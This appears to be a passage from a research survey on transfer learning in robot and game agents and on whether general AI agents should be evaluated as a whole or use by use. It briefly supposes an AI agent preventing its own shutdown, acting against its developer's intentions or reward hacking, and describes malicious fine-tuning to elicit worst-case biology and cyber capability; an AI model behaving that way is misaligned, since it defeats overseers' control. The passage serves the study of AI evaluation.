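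Pretraining can also overwrite useful abilities. Xia and colleagues tested this on LIBERO-Plus, the benchmark that alters familiar robot tasks. A model with no robot pretraining scored 59.9%, compared with 68.8% for one pretrained with all its weights free to change and 74.9% for one pretrained with its image-and-language component frozen. On WidowX, however, freezing lowered success to 54.4%, below the model with no robot pretraining.

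Whether pretraining helps may depend on how the fine-tuning is done. When Xia and colleagues fine-tuned on both robots' data together, action-only pretraining lowered success on WidowX from 63.0% to 55.5%. When they fine-tuned on WidowX data alone, it raised success instead, as the table shows. They also picked the best checkpoint for each robot, so small differences in the table deserve little weight. The kind of pretraining matters in other studies too. *LA4VLA* (2026) reports that, with identical fine-tuning, pretraining on instructions and actions without images beat both standard robot pretraining and no pretraining. In *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies* (2026), starting from a video-generation model made robot policies worse in both English and Greek.

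In an older experiment, pretraining helped on some tasks and hurt on others within one small set. Mandi, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards More Generalizable One-shot Visual Imitation Learning*, pretrained a policy on six simulated tasks and fine-tuned it on a seventh, repeating this with different tasks held out. The pretrained network had three attention layers and the one trained from scratch had two, so the comparison is close but imperfect. Pretraining raised success at stacking blocks from 79% to 98% and at fitting nuts onto pegs from 55% to 73%. It lowered success at moving drawers from 65% to 53% and at pressing buttons from 74% to 51%. Stacking and nut assembly both involve picking up an object and placing it precisely, as did other tasks in the training set. Fewer training tasks closely resembled moving drawers or pressing buttons. Similarity between tasks may therefore explain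 the pattern, although Mandi and colleagues did not test this.

### The missing specialist

None of these experiments included the strongest rival baseline, a model trained on one closely related task and then fine-tuned on the new one. For NitroGen, that would be a network pretrained on the most similar action role-playing game. For the Toyota team's breakfast-table task, it might be a policy trained only to set out plates. Matthews and colleagues could have started from an agent trained on an easier walking level.

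The Toyota team's smaller pretraining sets come closest to filling this gap, but they don't fill it, because using a quarter of the tasks makes the collection narrower without making it more relevant. The Gato experiments on held-out tasks did include pretraining on the same domain, with mixed results.

*SimToolReal* (2026) tests specialists on tasks close to their own. Six simulated policies, each trained to move one tool along one path, did much worse with a different tool or path, while a general policy handled both. But the specialists were not fine-tuned on the new tasks, and a policy that fails at first may still learn quickly. Kinetix's general agent, for example, could not solve the Hopper-Hard or Walker-Hard levels before fine-tuning, but learned both quickly with it.

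In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), policies that practised a single task did slightly better on it, on average, than policies that practised many. But 16 separate training runs took 2.9 times as many steps as one run on all 16 tasks to reach similar improvements. A developer with many tasks could therefore prefer the general policy even if each specialist were a little better.

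### Which predictions held

If the storage view is right, gains should be larger when the new task resembles the earlier training, and they mostly were. NitroGen gained far more on combat than on unusual game mechanics, and mismatched robot data hurt performance. The view's boldest prediction, that a related specialist would do as well as a broad model, is almost untested. The view is hardest to reconcile with the Toyota result that public data from other robots still helped when demonstrations were scarce, though a collection of that size may have contained similar tasks.

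Supporters of broad, large-scale training predicted that more pretraining would make new tasks easier to learn. The Toyota study supports this for long, unfamiliar tasks. The VLAFlow results contradict the simplest version of the claim, that adding more robot data is enough, since 5,000 hours of it made one robot perform worse until the training objective changed.

The evidence here is weakest for the view that adaptation must be trained. The Toyota policies and NitroGen had been trained only to copy recorded behaviour, yet both learned new tasks better than networks trained from scratch. *Task Specialization Fine-Tuning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also cites earlier work in which ordinary multi-task pretraining and fine-tuning was a strong, simple alternative to meta-reinforcement learning, which trains agents specifically to adapt. But fine-tuning adapts a model by changing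 its weights, and the view is mainly about models that must adapt without fine-tuning. Mandi and colleagues' policy, for example, stacked blocks in 98% of trials after fine-tuning but in none before it.

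## Can one model do a new task with no further training?

Some current models can do new tasks without further training, though less reliably than the tasks they trained on. The robot model π0.7, for example, has reported success rates that are often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on new ones. But such results are hard to interpret, because the tasks may be less new than they look and people or software may supply part of the solution during the test.

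### A prompt that describes how to do the task

π0.7 is a vision-language-action model with about 5 billion parameters, which Physical Intelligence presented in April 2026. The company's earlier models received only a short text description with each training example. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe a much fuller prompt and call it the main idea behind the new model. The training objective is still imitation. The table shows what the prompt can contain, with examples for peeling vegetables.

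| Part of the prompt | Example | Where it comes from during a test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Peel vegetables | The user |
| Next step | Pick up the peeler | A person, or a second policy trained to issue steps |
| Length of the episode | 8,000 time steps | A value near the fast end of the recorded episodes |
| Quality | 5 out of 5 | Always 5 |
| Mistake | No | Always "no" |
| Control mode | Joint positions | Chosen for the task |
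| Subgoal images | The scene a few seconds from now | An image-generating model |

The labels for quality and mistakes let the team train on data that developers usually throw away, including failed attempts, clumsy demonstrations and recordings of earlier models. Suppose half the recorded attempts at folding a shirt end with a crumpled shirt. A model trained without labels learns to produce both good and bad attempts, or a poor average of the two. If the attempts are labelled, it learns which movements go with a score of 5, and the operator can then ask for a 5. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer uses predicted returns for much the same purpose.

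Ai and colleagues tested this on folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked the demonstrations by quality and speed, and trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them, with and without the labels. As worse demonstrations were added, models trained with labels kept improving, while those trained without them could get worse. This is good evidence that labels make poor data useful, but folding was a familiar task, so the experiment does not show that labels help with new ones.

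Another experiment did test new tasks. The team trained one model without the 20% of its robot data with the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%, then tested both on short tasks for which it had collected no data, such as wiping headphones with a cloth. The model trained without the most varied data did much worse. Both models had the same amount of data, so the comparison separates variety from quantity, which RoboCat and the human-video study could not do. The result supports the view that breadth produces transfer, although better coverage of similar tasks could also explain it.

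### Folding shirts on another robot

π0.7's most impressive result involves a familiar task on a robot that had never done it. The company had collected most of its folding data on a small two-armed robot and none on its UR5e system, a pair of heavy industrial arms that stand at the sides of the table. π0.7 folded a shirt on the UR5e in 80% of attempts and completed 85.6% of the task on average.

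For comparison, Ai and colleagues asked ten of their most experienced operators to fold shirts by remote control on the same arms. The operators had an average of 375 hours of practice across all robots, but had never tried this task on the UR5e. They succeeded in 80.6% of attempts and completed 90.9% of the task on average. π0.7 therefore matched experts who were folding shirts with these awkward arms for the first time. The operators would presumably improve with practice, so the comparison does not show that the model folds as well as a person can with them.

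The combination of task and robot was new. The training data included other tasks on the UR5e, such as putting a bag in a backpack, and plenty of folding on other robots. π0.7 still had to do more than replay a recording. On the small robot, operators usually tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e π0.7 grasped the cloth from directly above, which suits the longer arms better. It may have learned that grasp from other UR5e tasks.

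π0.7 also follows instructions that contradict its training data. The models in the LIBERO-PRO tests kept making their usual movements even when the instruction changed. Ai and colleagues looked for the same fault by asking π0.7 to put dishes in the bin and rubbish in the dish tub, the reverse of what the data showed. They also asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when every recording went the other way. π0.7 did much better than the company's two previous models on both tasks. On the microwave task, it needed the subgoal images. The model that generates these started from large-scale pretraining on web images, so it could depict a result that no robot had recorded.

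### Was the air fryer a new task?

Physical Intelligence's main example of a new task for its π0.7 model was loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, for which the company had collected no demonstrations. According to its announcement, *π0.7* (2026), the model made a few false starts and completed only part of the task when it was just told to load the potato. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps: grasp the handle, open the air fryer, pick up the potato, put it in, close the air fryer. The company's older models did very poorly even with this coaching.

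Coaching changes no weights and includes no demonstrations, so each step is a zero-shot test. But the coach decides what the steps are and when to move on to the next. With coaching, π0.7 could carry out the parts of the task on an unfamiliar appliance, but it could not reliably put them together on its own.

The team later used its records of the coaching to fine-tune a policy that issues the steps itself. With this policy, the robot loaded the air fryer on its own about as well as it had with a coach. Teaching a robot this way takes little work because nobody has to record new movements, but it is further training on the task, so the result is no longer zero-shot.

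Physical Intelligence then looked for the source of the model's knowledge of air fryers. After "a lot of searching", it found two of its own episodes in which a robot closes an air fryer, and some data from DROID, a public collection of recordings of a single Franka robot arm. The company wrote that these episodes look "quite different" from what its robot did in the test, and took this as a sign that π0.7 combines behaviours in new ways.

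The Decoder's news article *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes this description because the arm in the DROID clip opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to the test. The article compares the problem to data contamination in language models, where test questions or near-copies appear in the training text.

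| | DROID clip | Test of π0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | One Franka arm | Mobile robot with two arms |
| Object | Bottle | Sweet potato |
| Opening the air fryer | Yes | Yes |
| Putting the object inside | Yes | Yes |
| Closing the air fryer | Shown in the company's own two episodes | Yes |

Together, the episodes cover every step that involves the air fryer. On the ladder of novelty set out at the start, the test therefore changes the embodiment, the object and probably the surroundings, but it is not a new kind of task. The change is still substantial, because a model that could only repeat whole episodes could not have transferred the clip to a robot with a different body.

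Ai and colleagues acknowledge that, with so much data, it is hard to determine which tasks are truly unseen, because a related skill may appear under another label or in passing during another task. They accept that π0.7 may be "remixing" behaviour from other situations, but reply that remixing is the essence of compositional generalisation. They add that the practical result is similar either way, since a user can ask the model to do a task instead of collecting data for it.

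The reply is persuasive that this counts as generalisation, because combining known parts in a new way is a real ability that earlier robot models mostly lacked. It is less persuasive about the practical result. Users have no reason to care where π0.7 learned the parts of a task if all of them are in the data, but they do if their appliance is unlike anything in the data, and the air fryer example provides little evidence about that case.

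π0.7's failure without a coach is evidence on both sides. If the model had simply recalled a matching episode, the bare instruction might have been enough. But when the task did succeed, a person had chosen the order of the steps, and so had done some of the recombining that the company credits to the model.

Retraining π0.7 without any air-fryer episodes and coaching it again would be a more direct test. If it still succeeded, those episodes were not essential. Even then, the task would be new only relative to the robot data, because the underlying image-and-text model has probably seen many pictures of air fryers. The company thinks the knowledge came from both sources. Retraining a large model for every disputed task would also be very expensive, and searching for episodes by label would miss skills recorded under another name.

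### Ten tasks absent from the robot data

In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) chose their new tasks by defining a task as a combination of a motion and a type of object. If the training data include folding a red shirt, folding a black shirt of another size is a familiar task, but folding socks is new because it needs a different motion.

Their model, DreamZero, has 14 billion parameters and comes from the chipmaker Nvidia. It starts from a network that generates video, and it predicts the robot's movements together with what the cameras will see:

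$$p(o_{\text{next}}, a \mid o_{\text{past}}, c, q) = p(o_{\text{next}} \mid o_{\text{past}}, c, q)\; p(a \mid o_{\text{past}}, o_{\text{next}}, q)$$

Here $c$ is the instruction, $q$ the robot's joint positions, $o$ the camera images and $a$ the movements. The first factor on the right predicts a video of the task being done, and the second finds movements that would produce that video. One network learns both together. The instruction appears only in the first factor, so if the model can generate the right video for a new task, it can use what it learned about movement from other tasks.

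Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of recordings from a two-armed robot, then tested it on ten tasks that were not in the recordings, including ironing, untying shoelaces and taking a hat off a mannequin. Each model made 80 attempts, in places and with objects that were also missing from the training data. The baselines were vision-language-action models trained on the same 500 hours, with or without thousands of hours of earlier robot training. The table gives average progress through the tasks.

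| Model | Ten familiar tasks | Ten absent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 62.2% | 39.5% |
| Baselines with earlier robot training | 27.4% (best one) | 16.3% |
| Baselines without it | Near zero | Below 1% |

DreamZero made the most progress at removing the hat (85.7%). Robots earn partial credit for getting part of the way through a task, so its average of 39.5% is not the share of tasks it completed. Ye and colleagues observed that the baselines with earlier robot training often reached for an object and tried to grasp it whatever the instruction. This earns some credit on many tasks, so part of the 16.3% reflects that habit.

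A second experiment shows how far progress and success can differ. Ye and colleagues trained another version of DreamZero on the DROID recordings and gave it two attempts at each of 20 tasks whose verbs do not appear in that dataset.

| Model | Average progress | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 49% | 22.5% (9 of 40) |
| GR00T N1.6 | 31% | 12.5% (5 of 40) |
| π0.5 | 33% | 7.5% (3 of 40) |

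π0.5 made slightly more progress than GR00T N1.6 but finished fewer tasks. DreamZero led on both measures, but its lead over GR00T N1.6 in complete successes is only four attempts, or about 1.2 standard errors. The evidence that DreamZero gets further on new tasks is stronger than the evidence that it finishes more of them.

Many of the instructions also included some of the planning. One shoelace instruction told the robot to grasp both loops at once and move its arms apart until the knot came undone. The model had to carry out a method that someone else had worked out, as with the air-fryer coach. The tasks also differ in how new they are. Ironing meant grasping an iron and moving it across a garment, which is similar to wiping a table with a sponge, one of the familiar tasks. None of the familiar test tasks is as obviously similar to untying a knot.

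Most of DreamZero's failures began when it generated the wrong video. When instructed to draw a line on a whiteboard, the model generated a video of the robot passing the marker from one hand to the other, and the robot then did so. This suggests that its performance on new tasks depends heavily on what the video network learned before it was trained on any robot data. That network was trained on web video, which presumably includes people ironing and untying shoes. The ten tasks therefore probably appeared elsewhere in the model's training data, even though they were absent from the robot recordings.

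Ye and colleagues also compared varied and repetitive training data. A model trained on 500 hours of varied data averaged 50% progress on easy pick-and-place tasks in new places, against 33% for one trained on 500 hours of repeated demonstrations of 70 tasks. The gap is a little over two standard errors. The tasks were familiar, so the result shows that variety helps a skill carry over to new surroundings, a weaker finding than the one π0.7's experiment suggests about new tasks.

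Model size had a less uniform effect, helping only the model trained to predict video. DreamZero made 50% progress on the same tasks with 14 billion parameters and 21% with 5 billion, while comparable models without video prediction scored 0% at both sizes. Similarly, extra robot data helped in VLAFlow only after the training objective changed.

### Unseen games with instructions

Games make it easier to test a model on many new tasks, because researchers don't have to build a physical setting for each one. The agent in *Game-TARS* (2025), from the technology company ByteDance, plays with a mouse and keyboard, as a person would. It trained on more than 500 games, and its developers then tested it on four browser games that were not among them.

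The training included practice at adapting to new controls. The developers reassigned keys at random, so that "move forward" might be X instead of W, and gave the new assignment in the prompt. They also multiplied the recorded mouse movements by a random factor, so the agent had to work out the right scale from the effects of its earlier movements. This method follows the view that models must be trained to adapt, but it covers only the controls, not a game's goals or rules.

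On the browser games, the agent's scores were close to those of people who had never played them, and it beat them at a jumping game and a flying game. Three features of the test favoured the agent. The developers reported its best score from at least five attempts at each game. An agent that clears a level in only one attempt out of five will clear it at least once in five attempts about two times out of three:

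$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

The human figure was also a best score, taken from at least four people, so neither number measures typical play. The games paused while the agent computed its next move, so in the jumping game, which counted levels completed in 20 seconds, the agent had 20 seconds of game time but unlimited time to compute its moves. The prompt explained the basic rules and controls, so the agent did not have to discover them.

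The games were new titles of fairly familiar kinds. One was a racing game, and the training set already included racing games. The agent also outscored GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on almost all of the maps tested in ViZDoom, a research version of the shooting game *Doom*, but it had trained on other shooting games.

A further experiment shows that whether a model reasons before acting can matter as much as what it was trained on. When the agent wrote out its reasoning before every move, its score rose from 445 to 986 on the number puzzle *2048* but fell from 13.2 to 7.2 on *Doom*. The developers attribute the fall partly to delay and partly to reasoning errors in which the agent concluded that it had already reached a goal. A zero-shot score therefore depends on how the evaluator runs the model as well as on its weights.

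DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025) is a game-playing agent built on Gemini, the company's large language model. DeepMind tested it on games held out from the agent's own training, including *ASKA*, a survival game about Vikings, and MineDojo, a research version of *Minecraft*. Although recordings of *Minecraft* were held out, Gemini's pretraining probably included many guides to the game. *ASKA* is a better test because it is newer and much less has been written about it. In both games, the controls and scenery may be new to the agent, but Gemini may already have learned from pretraining what a survival game usually requires, such as gathering wood before building a shelter.

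### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 avoids much of this problem. Its games are original and come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation also scores models on unpublished games, so a model cannot have read a guide to those.

The best score rose from 0.50% (as later rescored) at the March release to 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's context features.

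These in-context learning results are the strongest in this section on whether a model can do a new task with fixed weights. They go beyond the robot tests in one respect, because the model has to work out what to do, whereas a coach gave π0.7 its steps and DreamZero received detailed instructions.

The harness can make such a difference because what the model learns about a game is stored only in its input, and a long game can produce more images and notes than the input can hold. The harness then has to shorten or discard some of them. If the model finds on move 12 that touching a blue square opens a door, but the harness has discarded the record of this by move 200, the model must rediscover the rule or play without it. A low score could then result from lost information rather than an inability to infer rules.

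GPT-6 Astra can learn unfamiliar games almost perfectly with one kind of memory and much less well with another, so the claim that it can learn them is incomplete without saying which kind it used. The foundation treats the standard harness as the fair basis for comparing models because it does not favour any one company's features. The higher score shows what the model can achieve with good supporting software.

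If a harness also contained hints about the games, such as advice to test each button and look for doors, its author would be supplying part of the solution, as the air-fryer coach did. General features for managing context only help the model remember what it has found, without giving it any information about the rules. On that basis, the 99.9% counts as evidence of learning by the model and its software together.

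Keeping the games unpublished stops a model from memorising them, but developers have known the format since March and could train on many similar games. A model trained this way would still face new rules in each test game, but it would already have practised probing an unknown grid for its rules, so the test would no longer be new in that broader sense. The model's success would then be stronger evidence that adaptation must be trained than that breadth alone produces it.

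### The same rules in a new arrangement

Learn2Play Bench, from October 2026, changes existing games instead of inventing new ones. It reshuffles them while keeping their rules. This makes it possible to compare a model with itself:

$$D = S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{reshuffled}}$$

where $S$ is the model's score. A model that relies on remembered moves should lose much of its score when the arrangement changes, so $D$ should be large. A model that plays by the rules should score about the same on both versions, provided that the reshuffled game is no harder. LIBERO-PRO applies similar reasoning to robots.

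A small $D$ would rule out memorised solutions, but it would not show that the model learned the game during the test. Reshuffling leaves the rules unchanged, so the model may have learned them from its pretraining text. Evaluators can check for this by measuring improvement over repeated attempts. A model that learned the rules in pretraining should play well from the start, while one that is learning them during the test should begin poorly and improve. Evaluators can also change a rule without changing the game's appearance. A model that relies on what it learned in pretraining will keep playing by the old rule, at least until it adapts to its moves failing.

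## Should a general agent be assessed as a whole or use by use?

Users will give a general agent tasks that no evaluator has tried, and current models can do at least some of them. Researchers disagree about what this means for testing. Some think evaluators must assess the agent as a whole, finding out what it could do and how it would act beyond the tasks they tested. Others think evaluators should assess each use separately, because risk and usefulness depend on what someone does with an agent and where. Whole-agent assessment is mainly the developer's job before release, while use-by-use assessment falls mainly to the companies that build products from a model and the people who defend against its misuse.

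### The case for assessing the whole agent

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo drew the distinction underlying this question, between task-based and generalisation-based approaches to AI. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task, much as engineers design a separate appliance for each use of electricity. In the generalisation-based approach, a system can take on new tasks with little or no training on them, because it reuses what it learned elsewhere. Ngo's examples were agents that play *StarCraft* or Go for the task-based approach, and the language model GPT-2 for the generalisation-based one. OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word, but it achieved leading results on other language tasks. Ngo treats the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, because the boundary between one task and another is partly arbitrary. For example, AlphaZero learned board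 games by playing against itself and then played against other programs, and these could count as one task or two.

Ngo expects the task-based approach to work well where data is plentiful, as in driving. But he thinks some jobs are too broad to train for directly. A chief executive sets strategy, hires people and writes speeches, and each of these depends on the company, its rivals and the wider world. There are too few chief executives to learn from, and their work is very hard to simulate. A system that did this job well would therefore have to generalise from other tasks. Testing such a system realistically would also be hard, because the test would need much the same simulation as the training.

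In the Gato paper, Reed and colleagues warn that knowledge transfer between domains, which researchers usually want, could do harm if a multi-task sequence model carried a behaviour such as fighting in an arcade game into the wrong context. They also describe the tools for limiting harm from generalist agents as relatively underdeveloped. Gato itself gave little cause for concern about transfer, since training on dozens of other Atari games did not even help it learn Boxing.

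*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest case for assessing an agent as a whole. Developers of general-purpose models often fail to foresee what those models can do, so they could unintentionally produce one that is good at deception or at breaking into computers. The paper proposes dangerous capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations, which measure whether it tends to use its capabilities harmfully. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it acted against its developer's intentions.

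This rule applies whatever product the model is part of. Shevlane and colleagues point out that many governance proposals concentrate on high-risk uses, but that a sufficiently dangerous model could also do harm in an area that seems safe. For example, a travel company might build a booking assistant on a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Booking travel is a low-risk use, but the assistant has internet access and the same weights as any other copy of the model.

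The argument can be written as five premises and a conclusion:

1. Users can give a broadly capable agent far more tasks than evaluators can test.
2. The agent can do some of the untested tasks competently.
3. Some of these abilities could cause serious harm, either because someone misuses the agent or because it acts harmfully on its own.
4. Nobody can reliably tell from the test results which untested tasks the agent can do.
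5. An agent that behaves well in the tested situations may behave badly in others.
6. Therefore, a list of test results does not limit what the agent could do or how it might act, and evaluators must investigate both directly.

Premise 1 doesn't depend on transfer, because it is only about users and evaluators. Premise 2 can hold without transfer, because the model may have trained on a task that evaluators haven't tested. Gato's developers had a list of 596 control tasks and could test all the simulated ones. A language model learns from so much text that nobody has fully catalogued it, so the model may have skills that no evaluator has thought to look for. Someone who believes that networks only store separate skills should therefore still accept premise 2 for language models, though not for Gato. Premise 3 also needs transfer only if the harmful skill was missing from the training data.

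Transfer matters most for premise 4. If models could do only tasks very similar to those in their training data, evaluators who knew that data could predict roughly what else a model could do. NitroGen's results show a pattern that would help them, since pretraining improved performance far more on combat, which many games share, than on mechanics specific to one game. The results on ARC-AGI-3 are less reassuring, because the best models now score highly on unpublished games whose rules they have to discover. Premise 5 also depends on transfer, but of habits and goals, which could carry over differently from skills.

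The argument is stronger for more general agents. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) treat generality as one of four dimensions on which agents differ, along with autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity. They define it as an agent's ability to operate effectively across different roles, contexts and tasks. It ranges from agents built for a single task to agents that can move between domains.

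Separating generality from the other dimensions is useful because the same test result can mean different things for different agents. Suppose a program built only to sort invoices and a general office agent both sort 98% of invoices correctly. That result covers nearly everything the invoice program can do, but only one of thousands of things a user might ask the office agent to do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that generality matters more in combination with goal complexity, because an agent that can pursue complicated goals in many domains could replace human labour that an agent with only one of these properties could not.

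### The case for assessing each use

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler argued that very capable AI does not have to be one general agent. In his view, developers could reach superhuman performance on a wide range of complex tasks with many systems, each built for a bounded task. Evaluators could then test each system against its own job, and premise 2 would be much weaker. Ngo doubted that this approach would extend to the broadest jobs, for the reasons he gave about chief executives. Since then, companies have built many of their AI products on a small number of general models, so a product with a narrow purpose often contains a model with much wider abilities.

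Another objection is that a test of general ability may not measure anything definite. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) examine a few influential benchmarks that researchers treat as milestones towards flexible, general AI. They question whether these benchmarks have construct validity, that is, whether they measure the concept their users say they measure. A set of image-labelling problems measures how well a model labels those images. Researchers who call the score a measure of general visual understanding need a further argument, which they often leave out.

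A general agent's overall score can depend heavily on how the test counts tasks. Of Gato's 596 control tasks, 254 are DeepMind Lab levels, so an agent that mastered only those levels would succeed on 43% of the tasks. The paper also groups the tasks into 16 domains, and the same agent would succeed in only one of them, or about 6%. Both figures are correct, but using either to measure the agent's generality requires a reason for counting tasks or domains in that way.

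Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, apply similar reasoning to risk. They argue that most questions about safety make sense only once someone has specified the context in which a model is used. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The malicious content is on the page behind the link, which the model is not given when it writes the email. A model could avoid helping with phishing only by refusing to write such emails at all, which would also prevent its use for marketing and other legitimate work.

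The same difficulty arises with less serious misuse. A model cannot distinguish a curious adult's essay question from one asked by a student who is supposed to answer it alone. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should be where the harm would occur. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of blocked addresses, which work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the message.

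They also recommend measuring marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other technology. In earlier work with a larger group, they found that openly released models added little risk in automated detection of security flaws but a substantial amount in the creation of intimate images without consent. The finding on security flaws predates the current models, so it is weak evidence about the risk they add. Still, the difference between the two results shows why a single risk rating for a model can mislead.

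Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any context and that models should refuse to produce them. They also say their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to other failures, including accidents and reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on its objective. Premise 5 and the part of premise 3 about agents acting on their own are therefore mostly outside their argument.

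### Replies from each side

Supporters of whole-agent assessment can reply that the phishing example fits a model that only writes text. An agent might write the email, build the web page behind the link, send the message and collect the passwords. It would then have most of the context that the email-writing model lacked, and could recognise the attack and refuse. This is a good reply for attacks that one agent carries out from start to finish, but it is weaker against a careful attacker, who could give each step to a separate agent so that none of them had the full context.

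In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the surrounding system or the context in which people use it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Doing some of the assessment on the model is also practical. If a thousand companies build products on one model, its developer can test it once for skill at breaking into computers. Under use-by-use assessment, each company would have to run the test itself or assume that someone else had.

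The strongest objection from the use-by-use side is that nobody can test what an agent could do in general. Evaluators have to choose tasks, so whole-agent assessment also ends up testing a list of them. Shevlane and colleagues name nine dangerous capabilities to test for, including persuasion, long-term planning and the ability to build new AI systems. They describe their list as incomplete and accept that evaluators may not think of every route to extreme harm, and that risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how resilient society is.

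This reply is correct that both approaches work from a list of tasks, but that does not make a list of intended uses sufficient. The two approaches choose their tasks for different reasons. An evaluator who assesses the travel assistant use by use tests what the product is for, such as whether it books the right flights and protects payment details. One who assesses the whole agent also searches for the worst things its model can do, such as breaking into the airline's computers, even though no honest customer would ask for that.

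The two sides disagree less about practice than about principle. Shevlane and colleagues want tools for assessing both the model and the area of use, but concentrate on the model because they think those tools are missing. Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to continue red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses, but to use it for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, so that defenders can prepare. They suggest building stronger attack software for this purpose. Both proposals therefore require evaluators to find the most that a model can do. The main difference is that Shevlane and colleagues would use the result to decide whether to release the model, while Narayanan and Kapoor would use it to improve defences elsewhere.

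They also differ on who should do the testing. Shevlane and colleagues want outside audits, but they consider developers' own evaluations irreplaceable because developers know the model best and have the fullest access to it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer third parties to lead. A developer has a reason not to test thoroughly, because if it finds that its model helps attackers in ways it cannot prevent, it has to admit this or cancel the release.

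### Finding the most a model can do

A low score can mean that a model is unable to do a task, or that the evaluator did not ask in the right way. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better when it wrote out its reasoning step by step. The weights had not changed. Evaluators call the work of bringing out such hidden ability elicitation. If $E$ is the set of methods they try and $S$ is the model's expected score with a given method, their estimate of what it can do is

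$$C(\text{task}) = \max_{e \in E} S(\text{task}, e)$$

Adding another method to $E$ can raise this maximum but not lower it. The estimate is therefore a lower limit on what the model could do, and a better method may produce a higher score. The formula uses expected scores because a lucky attempt would exaggerate the model's ability.

Changes to the instructions, the software or the weights can make a large difference to an agent's performance. Coaching helped π0.7 load an air fryer, better context features raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, and fine-tuning let RoboCat stack a blue object on a green one with a real arm, which it had never managed before.

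The RoboCat result shows why elicitation should include fine-tuning, because an evaluator who tested only the original weights would have concluded that the model could not do the task. Fine-tuning also helps evaluators test models that refuse requests. Developers train many language models to decline dangerous tasks, so a low score on one may reflect refusal rather than inability. Shevlane and colleagues warn that tests at the end of development are likely to reveal little about the underlying model, especially after safety training.

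One objection is that fine-tuning may teach a model something new instead of revealing what it could already do. Comparisons with networks trained from scratch help to test this. For example, a network trained from scratch almost never managed to stack blue on green, so the demonstrations alone do not explain Gato's success at it. But whether the ability was hidden or new hardly matters for assessing risk, which depends on how much effort an attacker would need to produce it and whether starting from this model would be easier than starting from another.

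The question matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and retrain them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), released with two such models, says that a rigorous assessment should cover the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify a model, including fine-tuning. OpenAI asked whether attackers could raise the larger model to "High" capability, a danger level in its internal safety policy, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

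*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested an open-weight model by fine-tuning it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, the researchers used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and gave the model a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into practice systems. They then compared the fine-tuned versions with other open and closed models.

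The fine-tuned versions performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the High level in both areas. The release might slightly increase what open models could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI found that another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. The company's internal safety group concluded that the model had not reached the High level, and Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release it.

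This is much stronger evidence than a test of the released model alone would have been, because few attackers had access to training methods as good as OpenAI's. But it covers only the methods OpenAI tried. The weights will still be available when better methods appear, so the lower limit could rise. OpenAI also judged its own model, the conflict of interest that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

The design draws on both views of assessment. Training the model to be as dangerous as possible fits the whole-agent view, while comparing it with existing open models measures marginal risk, as supporters of the use-by-use view recommend. The design also shows the limits of elicitation, since OpenAI learned from fine-tuning how far the model could go in biology and cybersecurity, but not whether it had a dangerous ability in an area nobody had chosen to test.

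Elicitation also does not affect premise 5, because it shows the most a model can do, not what it tends to do. Shevlane and colleagues expect tests of behaviour to be the hardest to build. If a language-model agent says it does not object to being shut down, that is weak evidence of how it would act if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown. Because no evaluator can try every setting, Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing agents in as many as possible, concentrating on those likely to expose bad behaviour, and studying how behaviour generalises between settings.

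### How EU law defines a general-purpose model

The European Union's AI Act has some rules for AI systems in particular high-risk uses and others for general-purpose models whatever their eventual use. Article 3(63), quoted in a European Commission consultation paper (2025), defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition applies however a company puts the model on the market, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

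The definition does not state how many tasks make a wide range or how different they must be to count as distinct. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the EU's AI Office considered benchmarks "too immature" at the draft stage to be a reliable criterion for classifying models. Raji and colleagues had already raised a similar concern about general benchmarks.

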